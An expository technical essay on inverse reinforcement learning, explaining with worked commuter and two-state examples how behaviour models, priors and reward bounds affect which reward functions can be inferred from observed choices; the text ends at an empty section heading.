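# Recovering human reward functions from behaviour: what reward bounds and priors contribute

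## Rewards, choices and priors

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. The learner observes a person's actions, assumes that the person is pursuing some reward function (a rule that gives a number to each state and action), and infers that function from the actions. Economists study a closely related problem called revealed preference. Biologists have applied inverse reinforcement learning to animals, and engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to describe in numbers.

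Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the importance of inferring the right reward function depends on its use. A robot that only has to copy a demonstration can use a wrong reward function, provided the copy works, but a machine that has to serve a person's actual preferences needs the right one. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so every method adds assumptions. Two common ones are a reward bound, R, which means that no reward exceeds R in absolute value, and a prior, which assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions before any data come in.

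### States, actions and value

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. For example, a commuter at home in the morning can take one train straight to the office or another to an interchange. Two onward trains leave the interchange, and each gets the commuter to the office early nine times out of ten and badly late the tenth time. The states are home, the interchange and the office (early, on time or late), and the actions are the trains. The nine-in-ten chance is a transition probability, which is the probability of reaching a given state after a given action.

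Say that arriving by the direct train is worth 8 to the commuter, arriving early 10 and arriving late 0. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on, and the value of an action, Q, is the reward it brings at once plus γ times the expected value of the state it leads to. If the commuter does the best available thing at every later step, this becomes the optimal action value:

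Q\*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With γ = 0.9, the direct train has a value of 8 and the interchange route has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the interchange route is better. With γ = 0.85, the interchange route's value falls to 7.65 and the direct train is better, although the commuter's rewards haven't changed. To infer rewards from choices, we therefore have to know or assume γ.

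### Three models of choice

A behaviour model is the assumed rule by which a reward function produces choices. Skalse and Abate count three as standard. The simplest makes the person optimal: only actions with the highest Q\* ever occur, and the commuter goes by the interchange every morning. But people make mistakes and have limited information, so much of the literature makes the better action merely the likelier one. Under Boltzmann rationality,

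P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions open in s. The choice precision β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1 the commuter takes the interchange route 52% of the time, and with β = 10 about 73%. Recent work still starts here: *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this formula as the standard one. (Notation varies a good deal. Other authors write α, λ or μ for β, or use its inverse, the temperature, and some economists write β for the discount factor.)

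Soft-optimal behaviour, also called maximum causal entropy behaviour, comes from a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping choices spread out. The choice formula looks the same, with a different Q inside it:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · (1/β) · log Σ exp(βQ_soft(s′, a′)) ]

A logarithm of a sum now replaces the maximum. It is always at least as large as the maximum, and exceeds it most when several options are equally good. The interchange has two equally good trains, so with β = 1 its soft value is 9 + log 2, or 9.69, rather than 9. Discounting reduces this to 8.72, compared with 8 for the direct train, so the commuter goes by the interchange 67% of the time, where the same rewards earlier gave 100% and 52%.

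The gap between the last two figures comes entirely from how the models value future choices. A Boltzmann-rational commuter can make a mistake this morning but values each route as if they will make none later. A soft-optimal commuter prefers places with several good onward routes. Skalse and Abate offer a rough justification for this as a model of limited rationality, because someone who knows they make mistakes will tend to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. The choice of model affects the inferred reward. An observer who saw the commuter take the interchange route 67% of the time and assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the route has an advantage of 0.72, when the true figure is 0.1.

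Econometricians derived soft-optimal behaviour from a different model. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each option's reward gets a random private shock, and the person picks the best option with the shock included. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy weight is one, the two accounts give identical choice probabilities, so no record of choices can distinguish them. They still differ in what they imply about a person's wants. In the econometric account, the commuter who took the direct train on Tuesday had some reason to prefer it that day, while in the entropy account the commuter may have had none.

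### One choice between two options

Most of the difficulties already appear in a single choice. A person picks A or B and nothing follows. Let Δ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. With no future to count, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal behaviour coincide, and the person picks A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

Suppose the person picks A 90% of the time. Then βΔ = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, but this one equation can't determine both β and Δ. A fairly erratic person who likes A a good deal better (β = 1, Δ = 2.2) and a very precise person who hardly cares (β = 22, Δ = 0.1) would both pick A 90% of the time. Statisticians call the same formula the logit model. Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter* that the data determine only the products of the model's scale and its coefficients, so analysts commonly set the scale to 1. He warns that the scale still exists and matters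 when someone applies the model.

Suppose a machine can secure A for the person, but doing so lowers the reward by 0.5. The erratic person still gains overall, while the precise one has a net loss of 0.4. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of what econometricians mean by identification, Lewbel (2018) calls a restriction of this kind a free normalisation only when nothing of interest depends on it. One of his examples also shows that prices can resolve the problem. If the person picks A 90% of the time at equal prices, and half the time when A costs four dollars more, then A is worth four dollars more than B and β is 0.55 per dollar. This assumes that a dollar spent always lowers the reward by one unit.

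An optimal chooser would reveal even less. If they always take A, we learn that Δ is not negative but nothing about its size. Under the noisy models, we infer the size of Δ from the chooser's mistakes, so the estimate is only as good as the model of those mistakes.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

In a simple example, β is fixed at 1 and Δ has three candidate values, −2.2, 0 and 2.2, each with a prior probability of one third. The corresponding probabilities of picking A are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the person picks A once, each candidate's likelihood is the probability of that choice under that value of Δ. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives posterior probabilities of 7%, 33% and 60%. After ten choices, nine of them A, the posterior probability of Δ = 2.2 is about 97.5%.

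The support of a prior is the set of candidates it does not rule out in advance. If the support excludes 2.2, the same ten choices leave the learner more than 99.99% sure that the person is indifferent, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. A low prior probability is a less serious fault because evidence can raise it. If 2.2 starts at 1% and 0 at 99%, ten such choices raise the probability of 2.2 to 29%, and twenty (eighteen of them A) raise it to 94%.

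*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) infers rewards using Boltzmann rationality as the likelihood and a prior over the reward in every state. It suggests several priors. Someone with no opinion about the rewards can use a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax, which makes the reward bound the edge of the prior's support. Someone unwilling to name a bound can try an "improper" prior, which weights all real numbers equally and so has no finite total. A prior peaked at zero makes sense when most states probably do not matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the range makes sense when a few states are goals and the rest are not. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a change of behaviour model as a change of likelihood that leaves the prior unchanged, so models of irrational choice fit into the same scheme.

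### Identifiable, or merely uncertain

A parameter θ, representing whatever is unknown about the reward function, is identifiable if no two different values of it produce the same distribution of behaviour. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the usual definition, which is that the map from parameters to distributions is injective, or one-to-one. Lewbel describes identification as the question of what one would know given unlimited data, and notes that it comes logically before estimation.

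Having too little data causes a separate problem, which is uncertainty about the product βΔ. If A is chosen 9 times out of 10, the 95% interval for βΔ runs from about 0.2 to about 6. If A is chosen 9,000 times out of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 2.13 and 2.26. More data reduces this uncertainty but does not determine Δ itself, which can still be any positive number while β is unknown. The compatible set, which econometricians call the identified set, contains everything that would produce the behaviour under the assumed model. Here it consists of the pairs (β, Δ) whose product is 2.2. When choices extend over several steps, the set grows to include potential shaping, an adjustment that shifts reward between steps without altering any choice.

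The difference is easy to overlook in Bayesian learning because, as Lewbel notes, Bayes' theorem yields a posterior whether or not θ is identifiable. Suppose the only candidates are (β = 1, Δ = 2.2) and (β = 2.2, Δ = 1), with prior probabilities of 80% and 20%. Both assign the same probability to every possible record, so the posterior is still 80% and 20% after a million choices. This looks like a finding but is just the prior. When θ is identifiable and the prior includes the truth, the posterior normally converges on the true value.

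### Where the errors enter

The bound, the prior and the behaviour model can each be wrong, with different effects. Suppose there are two options, β is again 1, and a person picks A 90% of the time. If the learner assumes that no reward exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, Δ can be at most 1 and the probability of A at most 73%, so no amount of data will lead it to the right answer. If the bound is wide enough but the prior is lopsided, the learner may only need more data. A false behaviour model can fit the data perfectly and still give the wrong reward. If the person is indifferent but picks the first option listed 90% of the time, and A is always listed first, the learner will conclude that Δ is 2.2, and nothing in the recorded choices will reveal the error.

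*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines rewards, choices and priors in a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human sees. The game starts by drawing θ from a distribution that both players know. The robot watches the human's actions, updates its belief about θ, and acts. An optimal pair of policies exists in which the players' choices depend only on this belief and the current state. The game assumes that the robot's prior is correct, since it is the same distribution from which θ is drawn. Outside the game, a designer has to supply that distribution.

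In their small example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ uniform between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. If the robot sees the human make two staples, its posterior for θ is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with mean 1/6. Its best choice is to act as though θ were 1/6 and make ninety staples.

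If the robot stays the same but the human is an expert who simply maximises her own immediate reward, she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2. When θ is 0.45, the robot's posterior then assigns zero probability to the true value, even though its prior was right. The mistake comes entirely from the robot's model of her behaviour. The loss here is small, since ninety staples are worth 49.5 to her and the mixed batch is worth 50.

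Even after a robot's model is corrected to match the expert, a fixed model of behaviour can become wrong because people learn how the robot interprets their choices and adapt to it. At θ = 0.49, making one of each on her own turn earns the human 0.02 less than making two staples. But it leads a robot that expects expert behaviour to make fifty of each, worth 50, whereas two staples would have led it to make ninety staples, worth 45.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some such games the human's best reply is to depart from expert behaviour, and conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

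The bound limits the values that θ can take. In the office game every item is worth between 0 and 1, so the robot cannot represent a person for whom spare staples are clutter with negative value. The same paper's simulated navigation task draws each feature's weight uniformly from −1 to 1, so its prior would also rule out a hazard with a weight of −5. In that task the researchers also varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, and measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. Regret was lowest at intermediate settings. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random, and if it expects perfect behaviour, many different values of θ can explain the same path.

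## What perfect knowledge of behaviour leaves open

Suppose a learner has watched a person long enough to know exactly how often they take each action in every state. It also knows γ, β and the transition probabilities, and the person is soft-optimal. The learner still cannot tell what the person wants, because a large family of reward functions produces exactly this behaviour. Without a bound or prior, that family includes rewards that predict the person's behaviour perfectly in the current environment but very badly once the environment changes.

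### Deriving the compatible set

Let V(s) be the soft value of a state, (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_soft(s, a)). The soft-optimal choice rule then becomes

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q_soft(s, a) − V(s))),

and taking logarithms gives Q_soft(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s). But Q_soft(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Equating the two gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

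The learner knows everything on the right-hand side except V, and any function of the state can take its place. Putting an arbitrary function v in the formula gives a reward r. If the future is worth v(s′), then each action under this reward has the value (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft value of state s is then v(s), because the probabilities π(a | s) add up to one. This matches the assumed value, so a person with this reward would behave exactly as the learner observed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), prove that each v gives exactly one compatible reward and that every compatible reward can be obtained this way. Kang traces the result to work by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

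Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. Any two compatible rewards therefore differ by v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some v, which is potential shaping. Shaping adds v(s) when the person acts in state s and subtracts γv(s′) for the state s′ they reach. Acting in s′ then adds v(s′), which, once discounted, cancels the amount subtracted.

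Take two states and two actions, stay and switch. The person chooses each action half the time in both states, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Since log 0.5 is −0.69, two choices of v give these rewards:

| Action | v = (0, 0) | v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Switch from state 1 | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Stay in state 2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Switch from state 2 | −0.69 | −9.69 |

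In the first column, the person doesn't care what happens and so chooses evenly between leaving and staying. In the second, leaving state 1 gives 9 more reward than staying, but being in state 1 is worth 10 more than being in state 2. With γ = 0.9, that future difference is discounted to 9, so the two cancel and the person again chooses evenly. If γ falls to 0, they no longer cancel, and a person with the second reward leaves state 1 with probability 0.9999, while one with the first reward still chooses evenly.

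Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest member of the set, (1/β) log π(a | s), which assigns higher reward to actions the person takes more often. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus call it a pseudo-reward in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026). For the soft-optimal commuter, who took the interchange route 67% of the time, it gives −0.40 for boarding the interchange train and −1.12 for boarding the direct one. The route's whole advantage now comes from the first train ride, so this reward would still predict that the commuter travels to the interchange on 67% of mornings if the operator cancelled both onward trains. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic in this way.

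### Where the ambiguity does no harm

As long as the environment and γ stay the same, it doesn't matter which reward in the set the learner picks. Along any path, the terms that potential shaping adds and subtracts cancel, except for v(s) at the starting state. For example, shaping with v = (10, 0) adds 10 to the value of every policy that starts in state 1, so the difference in value between any two policies stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that someone who only wants to compare policies can use log π as the reward without further computation.

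The same holds for Boltzmann-rational behaviour, although the formula starts from a different place. There the value of a state is the maximum of Q\*, so an action's shortfall from the best one depends on how its probability compares with that of the commonest action:

r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − A(s, a), where A(s, a) = (1/β) log(max π(a′ | s) / π(a | s)).

In the two-state example, A is zero everywhere, and v = (0, 0) gives rewards of 0 instead of the −0.69 that the soft-optimal formula gave. Skalse and Abate show that, for both models, all compatible rewards rank all policies in the same order, provided the learner uses the rewards in the environment where it learned them.

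Optimal behaviour is compatible with more reward functions. The formula still applies, but the learner now knows only that A is zero for the actions the person takes and not negative for the others. Ng and Russell faced this problem when they formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. As Cao and colleagues recount, they characterised the rewards compatible with an optimal policy, then used a linear program to choose the one that best separated that policy from the alternatives. Some compatible rewards are useless. If v and A are both zero, every reward is zero, so every action is optimal and any behaviour fits. A reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else also fits.

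Skalse and Abate rule out the all-zero reward by assuming that the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so an action they never take must be worse, though by an unknown amount. If someone always takes A out of three options, a learner can't tell whether B or C is second best, and has to guess when A runs out. If the person instead chose noisily, taking A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, the learner could infer that B is second best. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except one with a single state and two actions, has some pair of rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour but rank policies differently. Some behaviour still determines the ranking. For example, if the person takes every action in every state, all policies must be equally good.

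### Moving reward between outcomes

The formulas so far treat reward as a function of the state and action. Cao and colleagues point out that this loses no generality in a fixed environment, because a reward that also depends on the next state affects behaviour only through its average over the possible next states. The learner therefore cannot distinguish between rewards that have the same average for every state and action. Skalse and Abate call a change from one such reward to another "redistribution", and prove that shaping and redistribution together account for all the ambiguity when behaviour is Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal.

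Taking the onward train gives the commuter a reward of 10 for arriving early, which happens nine times out of ten, and 0 for arriving late, so the average reward is 9. The average is also 9 if the rewards are 0 for early and 90 for late, or −991 for early and 9,009 for late. Commuters with these three reward functions behave identically, although the second and third strongly prefer arriving late.

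Suppose the operator improves the service slightly, so that the train is late 9.9% of the time. The real commuter's average reward rises from 9 to 9.01. Under the third reward, the average falls from 9 to −1, below the direct train's 8. A learner using that reward would therefore advise the commuter to switch to the direct train, even though the current route has improved.

### When the environment or the discount factor changes

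Four theorems by Skalse and Abate show how badly an inferred reward can fail in new circumstances. If the transition rule changes in even one state, the compatible set always contains rewards whose optimal policies under the new rule are wrong. The same is true if γ changes, provided the person's actions affect the next state in at least one state. Both results hold for all three standard behaviour models.

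The other two theorems measure how wrong the reward can be. Skalse and Abate calculate the distance between two rewards after removing shaping, redistribution and scale. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies alike, and the maximum, 1, means they are exact opposites. After either kind of change, however small, the compatible rewards span a distance of 1, whatever behaviour the learner observed.

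The two-state example shows why a tiny change in γ can do this. Suppose the person receives a reward of 1 whenever an action puts or keeps them in state 1, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, they choose that action 73% of the time. Shaping with v = (1000, 0) doesn't change this behaviour. But at γ = 0.89, the rewards and penalties added by shaping no longer quite cancel, leaving a penalty of 0.01 × 1000 = 10 for landing in state 1. The shaped reward therefore predicts that 99.99% of the time the person will choose state 2, when they actually still prefer state 1. An arbitrarily small change in γ has the same effect if v is large enough.

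These theorems describe the worst reward function in the compatible set, which a sensible method would not necessarily choose. Both examples needed rewards in the hundreds or thousands, which a reward bound could exclude. Ruling out rewards that depend on the next state would remove redistribution, but shaping would still be a problem. The expectation in γE[v(s′)] uses the old transition rule, so the shaping no longer cancels under a new one.

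### An action whose reward is known

One remedy, standard in econometrics, is to fix the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. In the classic application, a study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the analyst supplies. If the anchor action a₀ earns a known reward g(s), the formula for compatible rewards rearranges into

V(s) = g(s) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀].

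This gives one linear equation and one unknown for each state, and the system has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Once V is known, the formula gives every other reward.

In the two-state example, suppose the analyst knows that staying earns 0.31 in state 1 and −0.69 in state 2. The equation for state 1 is V = 0.31 + 0.69 + 0.9V, so V is 10. In state 2, V is 0. These two values give the second column of the table. If the analyst instead assumes that staying earns nothing in either state, V is 6.93 in both, and the inferred reward for switching is 0. An error of at most 0.7 in the assumed rewards for staying therefore produces an error of more than 9 in the rewards for switching.

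Kang correctly calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward with the chosen anchor fits any given behaviour. But the normalisation isn't free in Lewbel's sense. At γ = 0, the correctly anchored reward predicts that the person leaves state 1 with probability 0.9999, while the wrongly anchored one predicts 0.5. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that predictions for new transition rules or discount factors depend on the normalisation.

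The same paper generalises the anchor to cases where no single action has an obvious reward, by fixing the average reward in each state over a reference mix of actions. In medicine, for example, a separate set of records might contain outcomes under standard care but not the treatments that led to them. The average outcome for each type of patient then gives g(s), and the doctors' usual mix of treatments is the reference. The analyst estimates the policy and solves a linear equation like the one above to get the rewards. This replaces an assumption about one action with data, but it works only if the doctors were pursuing the outcome in the records.

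### More than one environment

Behaviour in a single environment depends on both immediate reward and the value of future states, so it helps to observe behaviour under the same reward in circumstances that combine the two differently. Watching a second person with the same reward, discount factor γ and environment adds nothing, because they would behave just like the first.

In the two-state example, suppose the learner also sees the person act with γ = 0. If they leave state 1 with probability 0.9999, the reward for leaving must be 9 higher than the reward for staying. Since they choose evenly at γ = 0.9, 0.9 × (v(1) − v(2)) must also be 9, so the difference in v is 10 and the table's second column is correct. If they instead choose evenly at γ = 0, v(1) and v(2) are equal and the first column is correct. In both cases, behaviour can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward,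 because adding one doesn't change what the person does.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version for two soft-optimal agents who share a reward but differ in γ or in the transition rule. Each environment has a formula for the rewards compatible with the agent's behaviour, and the learner looks for a reward that satisfies both formulas. The reward is unique up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that the only shaping terms possible in both are those that add a constant.

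Some changes fail this test. A learner might watch the commuter under two timetables, one in which onward trains are late 10% of the time and another in which they are late 20% of the time. Subtracting 9 from the true reward for the first leg and adding 10 to the reward for boarding an onward train would fit both records equally well. With γ = 0.9, the later 10 is discounted to 9, so the two adjustments cancel however often the onward trains are late. A timetable in which the first train sometimes runs straight through to the office would distinguish the adjusted rewards from the true ones.

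Even when the environments pass, small errors in the data may greatly distort the inferred reward. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 technically suffice in the two-state example. But if the person chooses evenly at both, and sampling error makes them appear to choose state 2 in 51% of cases at 0.89, the learner will infer that v(1) exceeds v(2) by 4. Its estimate of the reward for leaving state 1 will be wrong by the same amount. If the second discount factor were 0 instead of 0.89, the same error would shift the difference by 0.04. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how well conditioned the system of equations is, meaning how much it magnifies such errors.

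Analysts would also find it hard to identify two people who certainly want the same things and have different, known discount factors. Watching one person approach a deadline is more practical, because they plan ahead early on but act almost as if γ were 0 just before the deadline, when little future remains. Cao and colleagues show that observing someone throughout a task of fixed length can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step, the analyst knows what the final state is worth, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied futures. Assuming that reward depends only on the state can also help, but it does so by excluding other candidate rewards.

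### Choosing where to watch

If an experimenter can easily rearrange the environment but an expert's time is limited, it makes sense to choose the most informative arrangements. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives the first method for doing this with guarantees on the number of demonstrations. The learner first collects demonstrations in each of a fixed list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

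The guarantees assume that the expert is soft-optimal with a known β, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with a known limit on the size of the weights. Once the rough estimate is good enough, regret (including the entropy bonus) in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. For an environment not on the list, the guarantees include a second term for any part of the reward that matters there but that no listed environment can reveal. More demonstrations from the list don't reduce this term, but a tighter limit on the weights does, because the term grows with the square of that limit.

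Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations in environments chosen from a list of ten, they measured the worst regret over 1,000 new environments. They used two kinds of list, one in which all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree and one in which some were near-duplicates and some were unusual.

| Method | Regret × 100, evenly varied list | Regret × 100, unevenly varied list |
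|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly varied list, most of the gain came from using several environments, and choosing among them added little. The last two rows show that a reward inferred from one environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, even though transfer is the usual argument for inferring rewards.

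In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In these mazes the expert wanders evenly, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. In both tests, skipping the initial round of demonstrations worked better, so the theory is more conservative than necessary. However, the simulated experts followed the assumed choice rule exactly, and a wrong β adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove.

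### Demonstrators who fall short

Differences in skill between demonstrators can also narrow the set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the model of noisy choice. For each demonstrator, the analyst instead declares an upper limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. Rewards are at least zero and add up to one, which gives ε a fixed scale. A reward is compatible if every demonstrator stays within their limit under it.

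Suppose one cook always makes soup and another always makes stew, and the analyst assumes that the reward for each cook's dish is within 0.1 of the highest reward for any dish. The first cook's choice alone is consistent with rewards of 0.7 for soup, 0.2 for stew and 0.1 for bread. The second cook's choice rules these rewards out, because stew would be 0.5 below soup.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set whenever ε is small enough relative to the time the new demonstrator spends on actions that nobody has demonstrated before. A further theorem covers the case where nobody is close to optimal. It requires every badly wrong reward to conflict with at least one demonstrator's limit, so the limits must be close to the truth. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes very little. When analysts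 don't know the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them.

The method was tested on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. Under the inferred reward, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method that fitted all the demonstrations together, the shortfall barely decreased, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated the detours most demonstrators took as things they wanted.

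A serious weakness of this measure is that it would give a perfect score of zero to a reward that assigns every action the same number, since that reward makes every policy optimal. Such a reward also satisfies every demonstrator's limit, so no number of demonstrators can remove it from the set. To address this, Kim and colleagues choose the compatible reward that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be poor.

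Their test with a language model is more demanding, because a constant reward would score only 0.5. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the score was the proportion of comparisons in which the learned reward was higher for a correct answer than for one with at most one error. This proportion rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323.

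## What a bound on reward size rules out

The most misleading rewards in the earlier examples ran into the hundreds or thousands, so a reward bound R is a natural remedy. How much it excludes depends on the behaviour model. If the person always acts optimally, a bound excludes almost nothing that matters. If they choose noisily and the learner knows β, a bound can leave only one reward compatible with the behaviour, or none.

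### Optimal behaviour

An optimal person would act the same way if all their rewards doubled. The compatible set is therefore a cone, meaning it contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Suppose a person can move to either of two states at every step and always moves to state 1. If x is the reward for being in state 1 and y the reward for being in state 2, the behaviour shows only that x is at least y, so (x, y) could be (1, 0) or (1000, 0).

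With R = 1, the candidates shrink to a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). This set is compact (closed and bounded), so any continuous score has a highest and a lowest value on it. But the bound does not favour any point in the triangle over another, and the triangle still includes (0, 0) and every other pair within the bound where x = y. The bound removes (1000, 0) but keeps (1, 0), although both rank all policies in the same order.

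Ng and Russell proposed a linear program for choosing a point in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker write it out in full in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025). Each state has a margin, which is the expected value of the next state under the person's action minus its expected value under the best alternative. The program maximises the sum of these margins minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. No margin may be negative, and no reward may exceed R_max in absolute value.

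In the example, with γ = 0.9, state 1 has a value of 10x and state 2 a value of y + 9x. The margin is x − y in both states, so the program maximises

2(x − y) − λ(|x| + |y|).

Without R_max, this objective has no maximum when λ is below 2, because doubling any reward with a positive score doubles the score. With R_max = 1 the answer is (1, −1), and with R_max = 100 it is (100, −100). When λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs every margin and the answer is (0, 0). Zhu and colleagues prove that the zero reward is always optimal when λ is above some threshold. They add that R_max affects only the size of the nonzero rewards, not which ones are nonzero, so users can pick any positive number.

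The −1 for state 2 comes from maximising the margin, so it isn't evidence that the person dislikes being there. The person's actual rewards could be 1 and 0.9.

Zhu and colleagues tested the program with R_max = 100 on a grid of 256 squares with a known reward. The optimal policy under the inferred reward matched the optimal policy under the true reward in 94% of squares, and the two rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85. Cosine similarity ignores scale, which is appropriate here because the scale came from an arbitrary R_max. If a demonstrator switches between conflicting goals, the program is likely to return the zero reward, so Zhu and colleagues split the record into segments and infer a separate reward for each goal.

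Other methods choose the reward differently. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) keep rewards between −1 and 1. As in their later work on imperfect demonstrators, they suggest picking the reward that most favours the expert over a poor policy. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most popular methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward and treat it as the true one.

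Averaging over the whole bounded set avoids an arbitrary pick, but the result depends on the set's shape. Another paper by the same pair, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), shows that a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies likelier than others before any data come in. In the commuter example, suppose the rewards for boarding the direct train, the first train to the interchange and each of the two onward trains are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the interchange route is better 62% of the time, because the commuter can take the better of two onward trains. Lazzati and Metelli regard this as a bias and propose a differently shaped set that makes all policies equally likely. But the 62% is defensible, since a station with two onward trains offers two chances of a good one.

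### Noisy choice

When choice is noisy, the size of a reward affects behaviour. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward fits any behaviour if the agent is assumed to be optimal, but not under the maximum-entropy model. A bound on reward size can therefore rule out more reward functions when choice is noisy than when it is optimal.

Take a single choice with nothing to follow, and suppose the learner knows β. The logarithm of the choice rule gives

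r(a) = (1/β) log π(a) + c,

where c is the same for every option. The reward of the commonest option must not exceed R, so c is at most R − (1/β) log π_max. The reward of the rarest option must not fall below −R, so c is at least −R − (1/β) log π_min. This confines c to an interval of length

2R − (1/β) log(π_max/π_min).

With R = β = 1 and two options, A and B, the results are:

| Split between A and B | Length of the interval | Reward of A | Reward of B |
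|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2.00 | −1 to 1 | same as A |
| 75/25 | 0.90 | 0.10 to 1 | −1 to −0.10 |
| 88/12 | 0.01 | about 1 | about −1 |
| 90/10 | −0.20 | none fits | none fits |

When the choices split 88/12, the bound alone nearly determines the reward. When they split 90/10, no reward within the bound fits them, so β = 1 and R = 1 cannot both be right. Those two values together imply that anyone choosing between two options picks the worse one at least about 12% of the time.

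The inferred rewards are most precise just before the assumptions fail, so high precision is a reason to doubt them. If the true bound is 3, someone who splits their choices 88/12 between two options could have rewards of 3 and 1. A learner that assumed a bound of 1 would infer 1 and −1, with almost no apparent uncertainty.

The test applies to probabilities, which a short record estimates only roughly. Nine choices of A out of ten would not refute the pair, because a person who picks A with probability 88% would pick it at least nine times in about two thirds of ten-choice records. A record with 9,000 choices of A out of 10,000 would be long enough to refute it.

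If β is unknown, the same inequality gives a lower limit on it:

β ≥ log(π_max/π_min) / (2R).

With R = 1, a 90/10 split requires β to be at least 1.10, and a 99/1 split requires at least 2.30. Because β has no upper limit, a single split can't show that the bound R is wrong, however lopsided the split is. To test the bound, the learner needs outside information about β, such as prices. In the earlier example with prices, β was 0.55 per dollar and the split at equal prices was 90/10. The inequality then requires R to be at least two dollars, so an analyst who had assumed a bound of one dollar would learn that it was too low.

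### The two-state example with a bound

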